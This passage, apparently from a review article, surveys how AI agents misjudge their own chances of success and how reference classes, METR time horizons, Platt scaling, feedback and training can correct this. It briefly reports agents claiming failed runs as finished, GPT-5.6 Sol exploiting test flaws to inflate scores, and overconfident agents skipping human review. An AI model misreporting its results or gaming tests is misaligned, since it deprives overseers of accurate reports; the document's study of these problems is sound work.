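| All software repairs | 400 | 35% | ±5 points |
| Repairs to Rust programs | 50 | 22% | ±11 points |
| Memory leaks in Rust programs | 4 | 50% | About ±49 points |

The last class matches best but contains almost no information. A forecaster can combine it with the class above by treating the 22% as if it were worth, say, 20 extra tasks:

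(20 × 0.22 + 2) / (20 + 4) = 27%

The two successes in four attempts raise the forecast by 5 points. Like Kahneman and Tversky's correction, this moves the forecast a small part of the way from a broad average towards a more specific figure. The right number of extra tasks depends on how much success rates vary between kinds of Rust repair, because the broader class deserves less weight when those rates vary more.

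People who already have a conclusion in mind can argue for the reference class that supports it, a practice known as reference class tennis. An agent that picks its own class might do something similar, for example by filing a difficult repair under "simple one-line fixes". The harness can prevent this by assigning tasks to classes according to fixed features, such as the programming language and the size of the project. These features must be known before the work starts, which rules out the length of the finished patch, even though it may be a good guide to difficulty.

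### Logs and benchmarks

The closest reference class for a new task is usually a log of the same model's past runs, in the same harness, on the same kind of work. For each task, the log needs to record the forecast, the model and harness versions, and the outcome. A test or a person should determine the outcome, because agents often report failed runs as finished.

A log can also be used to correct forecasts of token use and time. Suppose that in ten past tasks, actual token use was 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.6 and 6.0 times the forecast. Eight of the ten tasks stayed within twice the forecast, so someone who accepts a 20% risk of overrun would double the next forecast. The same calculation would shorten most agents' time forecasts, because agents usually take less time than they predict, whereas a general instruction to be cautious would raise both kinds of forecast.

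Someone without a log can start from benchmark results. For instance, GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the software repairs in Kaddour and colleagues' tests, which is a better starting point for a similar repair than the model's own average forecast of 70%. But a single benchmark score averages over easy and hard tasks, so using it for every task shifts the forecasts without distinguishing the easy tasks from the hard ones. Results for each type of task are more useful, if the benchmark's developers publish them.

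### METR's success curve

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes results that a forecaster can use to derive a different base rate for each length of task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult the tasks are, rather than how long the agent works.

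METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula for the curve that METR fits to each agent's results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

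Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *p* is the agent's chance of success, α reflects its overall ability, and β shows how quickly its odds fall each time the task doubles in length. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the same curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(β log₂(*t*/*h*)))

Two points are enough to fix the curve. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success. This makes β about 0.56, and the curve gives these base rates:

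| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

If GPT-5 gave itself a 90% chance of succeeding at a task that would take a person eight hours, the class average used to correct that estimate would be 26%.

Newer models have much longer horizons. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours and its curve is as steep as GPT-5's, it has about a 79% chance of completing the eight-hour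 task.

These percentages describe a group of tasks better than any single one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome 83% of the time, whereas the fitted curve implied about 60% if attempts were independent. Something about the task other than its length often decides the outcome. An agent that could recognise this feature by inspecting the task would have information that the base rate lacks, but the low AUROCs in Kaddour and colleagues' tests suggest that agents often fail to recognise it.

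Task length is also a poor guide to AI success for some tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Human time may predict little outside software. They cite one study that found a weak relationship between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A curve fitted to such work would be nearly flat, giving almost every task the same base rate.

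The human completion times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With GPT-5's slope, this would change a predicted success rate of 50% to 34% or 66%. Someone using the curve for a new task also has to guess how long a person would take, which adds another error of the same kind.

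### When the model changes

A track record can go out of date within months. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. If both models' success rates fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, the chance of success on a five-hour task would have risen from 50% to 67%. The estimates are rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

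An outside view that extrapolates past progress helps only partly, because it can be too pessimistic when progress speeds up. In January 2026, Cotra used past growth to forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, she considered her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative".

An outdated base rate can make a good forecast worse. Suppose a new model succeeds on 70% of a set of tasks, up from its predecessor's 35%, and estimates a 90% chance of success on one of them. Correcting that estimate with the predecessor's rate gives 46%, while the new model's rate gives 74%. The uncorrected 90% is closer to 74% than 46% is.

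The remedy is to run each new model on some of the old tasks before using the record. With fifty tasks, the margin of error is up to 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a change from 35% to 70%. Published measurements may arrive too late because METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, and it does not cover every model. In May 2026, its list still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Old tasks also become less useful as models solve nearly all of them. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, relatively few were hard enough for the latest models.

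### When the harness changes

The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. That score came from OpenAI's own harness. In the benchmark's standard harness, the model scored 62.7%, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A forecaster who used the 99.9% score as the base rate for an agent in the standard harness would be too optimistic by about 37 percentage points.

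But a new harness does not always matter. METR compared its own simple harnesses with the commercial ones that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their models. Across repeated resamples of the results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Anthropic's harness 50.7% of the time, and GPT-5 had a longer horizon in OpenAI's harness only 14.5% of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. When the harness changes, it is therefore worth checking an agent's existing record on a sample of tasks before discarding it.

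### When benchmarks differ from the work

Benchmark tasks are usually cleaner than ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR likens their difficulty for people to that of work given to a new hire who knows nothing about the project. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. METR (2026) also reports that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

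Recent models show the same gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard it expects of employees. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

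Cheating can also inflate a benchmark's success rate. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests so often that its measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators counted those runs. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that at least 16% of successes on tasks longer than eight hours are illegitimate. If that share applied to a recorded success rate of 50%, the real rate would be at most 42%.

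A base rate from a benchmark is therefore likely to be too high for messier work, and a forecast corrected with it will still be optimistic. Old records from weaker models give rates that are too low, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. A forecaster can use a small log of real tasks to find out which is larger.

### When a task has no class

For some tasks, often very long ones, nobody has a record of anything similar. Before the November update, METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Extending the curve from shorter tasks is risky, since Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should follow the same pattern. Work that takes a person months also tends to involve other people, while METR's older tasks were all self-contained.

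When a task has no close precedent, a forecaster can use a broader reference class and report more uncertainty. If an agent has never translated a legal database into a new format, its record on all large data conversions may still be better than no record. If those conversions succeed anywhere from 20% to 70% of the time, depending on the type, reporting that range is more honest than reporting 45%. Parts of a rare task may also be common. The agent may have made hundreds of attempts at reading the old format or writing tests, and the forecaster can use those attempts to see which part is most likely to fail.

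Very high success rates are hard to establish even for common tasks. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. An agent that has succeeded 20 times out of 20 might still have a 10% failure rate, because an agent with that rate would succeed 20 times in a row about 12% of the time.

### Recalled and measured base rates

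Asking a model to consider base rates is different from giving it a measured rate. Kahneman's question to Seymour Fox worked because Fox knew how other textbook teams had done. A model asked how often it completes software repairs has to rely on its training text, which mostly describes earlier models in other harnesses. It may recall an outdated figure or make one up. The base-rate prompts in the 38-prompt study relied on this kind of recall, so their uncertain benefit is weak evidence about the value of giving a model a measured rate.

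Even a measured success rate may not help if the forecaster can ignore it. A model might read that similar tasks succeed 35% of the time, find a reason this one is different, and still estimate a 90% chance of success. The harness can avoid this by getting the agent's estimate first and then applying the formula itself.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving the same tasks to four groups of agents. One group would forecast without a base rate, another would first recall one, and a third would receive a measured one. The fourth would forecast as the first group did, and the harness would then apply the correction. Giving some agents in the third group a false rate would show how closely they follow it. Comparing how much forecasts drop on completed and failed tasks would show whether the base rate also helped agents tell which tasks they would complete.

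## Feedback, recalibration and training

Replacing a forecast with a base rate leaves the forecaster as optimistic as before. Feedback on past forecasts is meant to improve the next one, and people get that feedback by seeing how their tasks turned out. A developer can also show an agent its results, correct its forecasts with a formula, or retrain the model. Each method can teach the base rate of success, or help the agent recognise which tasks it will fail.

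### What people learn from outcomes

In 2008, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld tested a simple form of feedback. In two experiments, students counted sheets of paper or wrote essays. Before predicting how long a similar task would take, some of them learned how long the previous one had taken. In a third experiment, the researchers approached people in places such as fast-food restaurants and video arcades, and told some of them other people's average time. Feedback made predictions more accurate in all three. People received a measured time for nearly the same activity just before they predicted, and they could use it without working out why their memories were wrong.

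Software developers have found it harder to learn how far to trust their own estimates. In *The Role of Outcome Feedback*, Gruschke and Jørgensen (2008) followed five students and ten professionals through several programming tasks. For each task, the developers estimated the work, judged how uncertain the estimate was, did the task and then saw how far off the estimate was. Most started overconfident and stayed that way. Those who improved used an explicit method instead of intuition to judge uncertainty, but using one did not guarantee improvement.

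Extra reflection did not help either. In *The Impact of Lessons-Learned Sessions* (2009), Jørgensen and Gruschke had twenty professionals estimate and complete the same five tasks. Half spent at least 30 minutes after each task analysing what they had learned about estimating. Their estimates were no more accurate than the other half's, and their judgments of uncertainty were no more realistic. In a follow-up with 83 professionals, feedback about other people's estimates led to more realistic judgments than the same feedback about their own. People may find it easier to excuse their own errors, like the students who treated their delays as one-offs.

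Small samples are another obstacle. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that each task will stay within her estimated range, but the true chance is only 60%. After five tasks, there is a 34% chance that at least four have stayed within it, which would give her little reason to doubt herself. Checking a probability takes many outcomes, whereas a single measured duration can improve the next time estimate.

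Forecasting tournaments provide many outcomes against which to check predictions. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran a team in a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) reports that a training module of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training. The module taught forecasters, among other things, to look for comparison classes, update their forecasts and review their mistakes. Practice also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training.

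An earlier analysis of the tournament, by Mellers and colleagues (2014), found that training improved both calibration and resolution, which is closely related to discrimination. The training therefore did more than make people cautious. The study could not show which parts of the training were responsible. The questions concerned world events with clear outcomes, so forecasters had no plans of their own to defend.

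### Showing an agent its results

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from success and failure within a session. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for a mistake. Before deciding whether to accept, the model estimated its chance of success. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. The model could still see earlier contracts, decisions and results, but a declined contract produced no result.

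To control the success rate, the researchers used 271 exercises that all the original models had solved and 193 that they had all failed. They built one sequence for each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so at each position, half the sequences had a solvable contract. On average, accepting every contract would break even, and forecasting perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

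All the models were still overconfident at the ninth contract. Most had become slightly better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, but several smaller models had become worse. Even so, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the end, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts.

Profit depended little on better discrimination, as the results for two models show. GPT-4.1's AUROC rose slightly, but its confidence hardly changed and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve and its forecasts fell only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers, and its profit rose.

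A small drop in confidence can have this effect because the models were risk-averse. They fairly consistently accepted contracts above some threshold of confidence, and a cautious model's threshold is above 50%. Suppose a model accepts any contract it rates at 75% or more. It rates six contracts at 90% and can solve four of them. It rates another four at 80% and can solve one. It accepts all ten and breaks even. If failures then lower every forecast by 10 points, it accepts only the first six and earns $2. It still ranks the contracts as before, and its average forecast is still 76% when only half are solvable.

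The results therefore taught some models to be more cautious, but taught them little about which contracts they would fail. Eight earlier results are also not much evidence. If a forecaster starts with an expected success rate of 80% and gives that belief the weight of 20 past tasks, four successes in eight should lower it only to

(20 × 0.80 + 4) / (20 + 8) = 71%

So some remaining overconfidence is reasonable. A forecast that barely moves is harder to justify, especially since the researchers warned the models that some contracts were very challenging. They also told the models in the prompt that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident". But a single failure is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated agent that forecasts 80% should fail one time in five. A running count, such as "you forecast 80% on average and succeeded in 11 of 20 tasks",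 would be more useful.

### Giving an agent more information about the task

An agent may also overestimate its results because it doesn't know what the task requires. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* with scientific tasks such as using pictures to estimate how far away galaxies are and predicting how RNA molecules fold. The agent had to find a suitable specialist model on its computer and write code to run it. Depending on the condition, the researchers gave the agent only the task, or also named the specialist model, explained how to load it, or supplied a full recipe. In some conditions, the agent also had to predict its score.

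Agents overestimated their scores on average. More information reduced the overestimation, and the full recipe reduced it most. Reasoning in writing before acting made almost no difference. The smallest of the three main models was more overconfident than the other two, which were similar.

Information may have helped mainly by improving the agents' work. In the galaxy task, the best possible score was 1, and predicting the average distance for every galaxy would score 0. Without the recipe, agents averaged between −0.4 and −0.7, depending on what else they knew and how much time they had. With the recipe, every completed run matched the reference score of 0.753. An agent that always predicted 0.75 would therefore be far too optimistic without the recipe and almost exactly right with it, even if it had learned nothing about its own abilities. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement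 came from better forecasts.

Wiedmann and colleagues also gave two models a tool that scored their current answer against the correct solution. This sharply reduced overestimation and raised scores, while asking agents to verify their work did neither. Without the tool, about three quarters of runs checked only the answer's format, and even the strictest instruction to verify raised the share that checked answers against reference data only from 19% to 22%. With the tool, that share roughly tripled.

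An agent doing ordinary work has no tool that gives the right answer, but it may have a weaker check, such as a set of tests. This feedback is about the task at hand, so it can reveal a failure that a general success rate would miss. But it comes only after the agent has done some of the work, so it cannot help the agent decide whether to start.

Feedback from a single run can also mislead an agent, because the outcome may be mostly luck. When Wiedmann and colleagues ran each setup five times, 42% of the setups finished in some runs but not in others.

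### Keeping the lesson

An agent doesn't carry what it learned in one session into the next unless someone stores it. Without that record, a model whose estimates had become cautious by the ninth contract would start the next sequence with estimates as optimistic as those it gave at the start of the first.

The harness can save past forecasts and outcomes in a file and show them to the agent at the start of each session. But the agent may barely change its forecasts in response, as happened with GPT-4.1. The alternative is to correct the forecasts after the agent makes them.

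Agents suit this approach better than people do. A harness can record hundreds of forecasts in the time a student takes to write one thesis, and the same version of a model is likely to keep making similar errors. A planner may also lower her estimates to offset an uplift, but an agent that never sees the correction can't adjust for it.

### Platt scaling

A common correction is Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes. It first converts each probability *q* to log-odds:

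logit(*q*) = ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

A forecast of 50% has log-odds of 0, higher forecasts have positive log-odds, and lower ones have negative log-odds. The method multiplies the log-odds by a number *a*, adds a number *b*, and converts the result back to a probability:

corrected forecast = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × logit(*q*) + *b*))

The analyst chooses the *a* and *b* that make the recorded outcomes most likely. Changing *b* moves all the forecasts up or down, and *a* sets how far apart they are. For an overconfident agent whose forecasts carry some information, the fit might give *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1.5:

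| Agent's forecast | Log-odds | After correction | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −1.50 | 18% |
| 70% | 0.85 | −1.08 | 25% |
| 90% | 2.20 | −0.40 | 40% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.80 | 69% |

The number *a* works much like predictability in Kahneman and Tversky's correction. If an agent's forecasts are unrelated to its results, the fit sets *a* near zero, and every task gets the same forecast, the past success rate. A forecast of 100% has infinite log-odds, so the analyst must lower it slightly, to 99.9% for example. This matters for models such as Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts before starting work averaged 99%.

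Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews of finished patches. This reduced ECE to 0.01, but AUROC stayed at 0.58.

Yang and colleagues tried the same kind of formula on the eight models in their simulated home. For the forecasts made before each task, the formula corrected the model's confidence that its forecast was exactly right but did not change the forecast.

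| Model | ECE before correction | ECE after correction | AUROC of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.77 |

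Calibration improved for every model. DeepSeek had the worst calibration before correction but the second-best AUROC, so its confidence was informative even though it was far too high. Terra had the best calibration and the second-lowest AUROC. Someone choosing a model by its uncorrected ECE would have preferred Terra to DeepSeek, even though a formula can correct much of DeepSeek's overconfidence but can't raise Terra's AUROC.

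### Fresh data and unchanged rankings

A fitted formula needs testing on tasks that weren't used to fit it. Fitting *b* makes the average corrected forecast equal the success rate on the tasks used, however poor the agent's judgment, so overconfidence on those tasks is always zero and a low ECE is partly guaranteed. With 100 tasks and a 35% success rate, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the formula could be off by that much on new tasks even if nothing else has changed.

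Yang and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the tasks into five groups, fitting the formula on four and testing it on the fifth, and repeating this until they had tested it on every group. They averaged the results over three different divisions. They kept all reports from one task in the same group, because otherwise the formula could have been fitted on one step of a task and tested on the next.

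Even this procedure shows only that the formula works on similar tasks done by the same model. Like a base rate, the formula can go out of date when the model or harness changes.

Fresh data cannot improve how the formula ranks tasks because, like the correction towards a class average, the formula keeps the forecasts in the same order as long as *a* is positive.

A result from Yang and colleagues shows that confidence scores can look well calibrated even when they don't separate correct reports from incorrect ones. After each step, Gemini 3.8 Flash reported whether the step had made progress, changed nothing or undone earlier work, and how confident it was in that report. A correction formula lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of these confidence scores from 0.20 to 0.0003, by far the best result in the test. But the original scores had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance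 at separating correct reports from incorrect ones, and the corrected scores all fell into a single bin, which essentially reflected how often Gemini was right overall.

### Training a model to judge what is possible

Training changes the model itself, so the correction lasts beyond the session. Unlike a formula, training can teach the model to use features of a task that its earlier forecasts left out. It requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and users of commercial models usually don't have that access.

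Lin and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to judge attempts at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. As in their main tests, the model had to predict how many more tokens it would need to finish, or answer "impossible" if it could not succeed within the limit, here 2,500 tokens. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning, training the model on examples with correct answers.

Fine-tuning on 794 examples raised the model's accuracy at judging whether success was possible from 25.5% to about 90%. Half of the test cases were possible, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Lin and colleagues think the model already had the ability and mainly needed to learn the right answer format. Learning the format and the base rate could explain a rise to 50%, but any further gain required telling possible cases from impossible ones. In one version, the trained model correctly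 classified 94% of the possible cases and 87% of the impossible ones.

Some of this skill may come from a simple cue. The prompt included the number of tokens already used, and an attempt that has nearly exhausted its budget is less likely to succeed. A model could learn this without understanding the puzzle.

Predicting how many tokens remained was much harder for the model. After fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, 47% of its ranges contained the true value, up from 10.5%. When the researchers trained it on wide ranges, that share reached about 90% or more, but the midpoints of the widest ranges were typically off by about 170%.

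Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning failed because of the rewards. The model received 0.2 for correctly answering "impossible". When success was possible, it received up to 1.8 for a narrow range that contained the true value and nothing for a range that missed it. The untrained model rarely produced a good range, so its average reward was only 0.021. Answering "impossible" every time earned an average of 0.100, so the model, which had been optimistic before training, learned to give that answer whether or not success was possible.

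The skill also transferred poorly. When Lin and colleagues trained models on one task and tested them on another, the models kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the original task. In two of the three tests, none of their ranges contained the true value. Training directly on software repairs worked badly too. Only 53% of the model's answers were in a valid format, and in 29% of cases it correctly judged whether success was possible. A developer would therefore probably need to train and test the model on each kind of work.

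### Rewarding honest confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues combine the usual reward for a correct answer with a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the model's stated confidence, the reward is

*y* − (*q* − *y*)²

The second part is the Brier score of a single forecast. If the answer's true chance of being correct is *p*, the expected reward is

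*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence, *q*, equals its chance of being correct, *p*. If that chance is 30%, stating 30% confidence gives an average reward of 0.09, while stating 90% gives −0.27. The reward also grows with *p*, so the model still gains from finding better answers. With only the Brier penalty, it could avoid any loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

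Damani and colleagues found that this reward improved the calibration of question-answering models without reducing their accuracy, including on types of questions not in the training data. But an agent takes many steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded, so its training has to connect early forecasts with a much later result.

### Learning to predict one's own failure

Hathidara makes this connection by scoring the confidence at every step against the final outcome. In the main experiment, a version of Qwen2.5-7B did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based game, attempting each task six times during training. The reward combined task success, the accuracy of the confidence attached to each action, and a small bonus for correct formatting. Four versions of the reward also included a term to keep the confidence scores from bunching together or reaching extremes. A control version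 rewarded only success and correct formatting.

| | Untrained | Control | Trained on confidence (four versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9–20.3% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.253 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64–0.70 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC among attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59–0.66 |

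Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning the base rate. Although 20% of attempts succeeded, they contained only 5.7% of all steps, because failed attempts ran longer. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Forecasting 5.7% at every step would give a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943 = 0.054, which is as good as the worst of the four trained versions and not much worse than the best.

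The rise in AUROC shows that the agent also learned something about individual tasks. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence scores, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, compared with 49% before training. But the agent did not get better at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. Hathidara concludes that it learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail.

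"Earlier" matters because the untrained agent could already sort whole tasks fairly well after a few steps. If it had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, it would have succeeded in 36% of them. After training, the figure was 35% to 36%.

The training method helps explain why the agent learned more about how hard tasks are than about whether a given attempt will succeed. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward lowers the agent's confidence at every step, including the first. The agent learns that the task is hard, but it can learn what distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones only from tasks that have both.

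In a second text game, TextWorld, training did help the agent tell attempts at the same task apart. The AUROC for this rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but there was no gain over the whole attempt. The agent's base rate of success also rose from 15% to 26% during training, so a correction formula fitted to the untrained agent would have been out of date by the end.

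For the household tasks, a formula could probably have produced most of the improvement in calibration with far fewer resources, but it could not have produced the better forecasts at the first step. When Hathidara tested the untrained agent on 64 tasks and had it always choose its most likely output, its confidence at the first step was exactly 50% on every task. Any formula would still have given all 64 tasks the same forecast.

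## Acting on a corrected estimate

Formulas and training can both make an agent's forecasts more accurate, but better forecasts matter only if they change a decision, such as whether to start a task, continue it, or ask a person for help.

### The break-even chance

Suppose that success brings a gain and failure causes a loss, both compared with not trying. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt pays off on average when

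*p* × gain > (1 − *p*) × loss

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than loss / (gain + loss). If the gain and the loss are equal, the break-even chance is 50%.

GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the software repairs in Kaddour and colleagues' tests, but its average estimate of the chance that a finished patch worked was 73%. Suppose a working patch is worth $100 and a broken one costs $100 to find and undo. Using the model's estimate, submitting a patch seems to be worth 0.73 × $100 − 0.27 × $100 = $46 on average. Using the actual success rate, it is worth 0.35 × $100 − 0.65 × $100 = −$30.

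The same error can be harmless when the stakes are different:

| Loss from a broken patch | Break-even chance | Expected value at 73% | Expected value at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 20% | $66 | $19 |
| $100 | 50% | $46 | −$30 |
| $400 | 80% | −$35 | −$225 |

Whichever estimate is right, the agent should submit the patch in the first row and not in the last. Correcting the estimate changes the decision only when the break-even chance is between 35% and 73%, which here means a loss of between about $54 and $270. Within that range, an agent that gives every patch the same 35% chance of working will submit none of them, including those that work.

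When an agent decides whether to continue a task, only future costs count. Suppose it has spent $8 on a task worth $10, needs another $2 to finish, and has a 30% chance of success. If failure costs nothing more, continuing is worth 0.30 × $10 − $2 = $1, even though a 30% chance of success would not have justified spending the full $10. If the agent has underestimated the remaining cost, as agents tend to do, and it is actually $4, continuing loses $1 on average.

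Overconfidence also makes human help look less valuable. Suppose a reviewer charges $30 per patch and catches every broken one before it causes the $100 loss. If 35% of patches work, each reviewed patch is worth 0.35 × $100 − $30 = $5 on average, which is better than submitting it unchecked or giving up. An agent that believes 73% of its patches work expects $43 with review and $46 without, so it skips the review.

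### Stopping runs that look hopeless

One simple rule is to end a run as soon as the agent judges that it can no longer succeed. Lin and colleagues asked models for this judgment at every step of recorded runs. They calculated that the rule would have avoided 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

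Claude Opus 4.7 was the least likely to give up. The rule would have stopped 62 of its 169 failed runs, and it wrongly judged success impossible at 2.2% of the steps in successful runs. For GPT-5.2 Instant, the rule would have stopped 124 of 215 failed runs, but the model made the same error at 6.6% of the steps in successful runs. Savings were largest in the warehouse simulation and the software repairs. They were close to zero in the search questions because most runs ended before the model detected a problem.

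Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose 50 of 100 runs fail and each failed run costs $1 in tokens. At the top of both ranges, the rule saves $32 and loses about four successes, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about $8. This calculation leaves out the tokens needed to ask for a judgment at every step. For more valuable work, the harness could alert a person instead of ending the run, which would reduce the loss from a false alarm.

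### Whether decisions follow stated beliefs

A better estimate helps only if the agent acts on it, and the evidence on whether agents do is mixed. In the contract experiment, they did. Barkan and colleagues fitted a separate cut-off in stated probability for each level of profit so far, and these cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of a model's decisions. The models made poor choices mainly because the probabilities they stated were too high.

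*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, August 2026) reported a very different result. Twelve models played an analyst whose client asks whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. The model could give a probability, search the web, or tell the client that nobody can know. The models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when they had only the question, and 54.0% of the time when they were given a full panel of real market indicators. The probabilities hardly changed, with their average distance from 50% rising from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

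Invented evidence had a similar effect in a separate experiment. The models offered a probability in 24.5% of cases with a short panel, 37.6% with a full panel of real data, and 36.8% with a full panel of entirely false numbers. Three Claude models accounted for most of the increase. Four other models never offered a probability, and three nearly always did.

The 48-point rise is less alarming than it looks, because Aggarwal counted any probability as a commitment, even one of 52%. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% would reduce the 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the models' answers therefore gave the client a probability not far from 50%.

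Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a correct answer and nothing for abstaining, and varied the penalty for a mistake from 0.1 to 100 points. Answering breaks even at about 91% confidence when a mistake loses 10 points, and at about 99% when it loses 100. But the models answered almost every question whatever the penalty, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

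Differences between the experiments may explain much of the conflict. Barkan and colleagues asked for the chance that the model's own code would work, which is directly relevant to whether to accept a contract. Aggarwal's models gave the chance that a price would rise. A model can believe this chance is about 50% and still think the client would like to hear it, so its answer doesn't have to contradict its belief.

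The order of the questions may also matter. Barkan and colleagues had the model write its probability and then its decision in the same reply, so it could have based the decision on the number. When Aggarwal first asked models whether the outcome was knowable, they called it unknowable 90% of the time and gave a probability in only 0.4% of those cases.

In the contract experiment, a success always earned a dollar and a failure always cost one. A model that accepts anything it gives more than a 75% chance of success would look fairly sensible there, but reckless if a failure cost 100 times what a success earned. Both results would make sense if models act on their confidence but barely adjust their cut-off when the stakes change.

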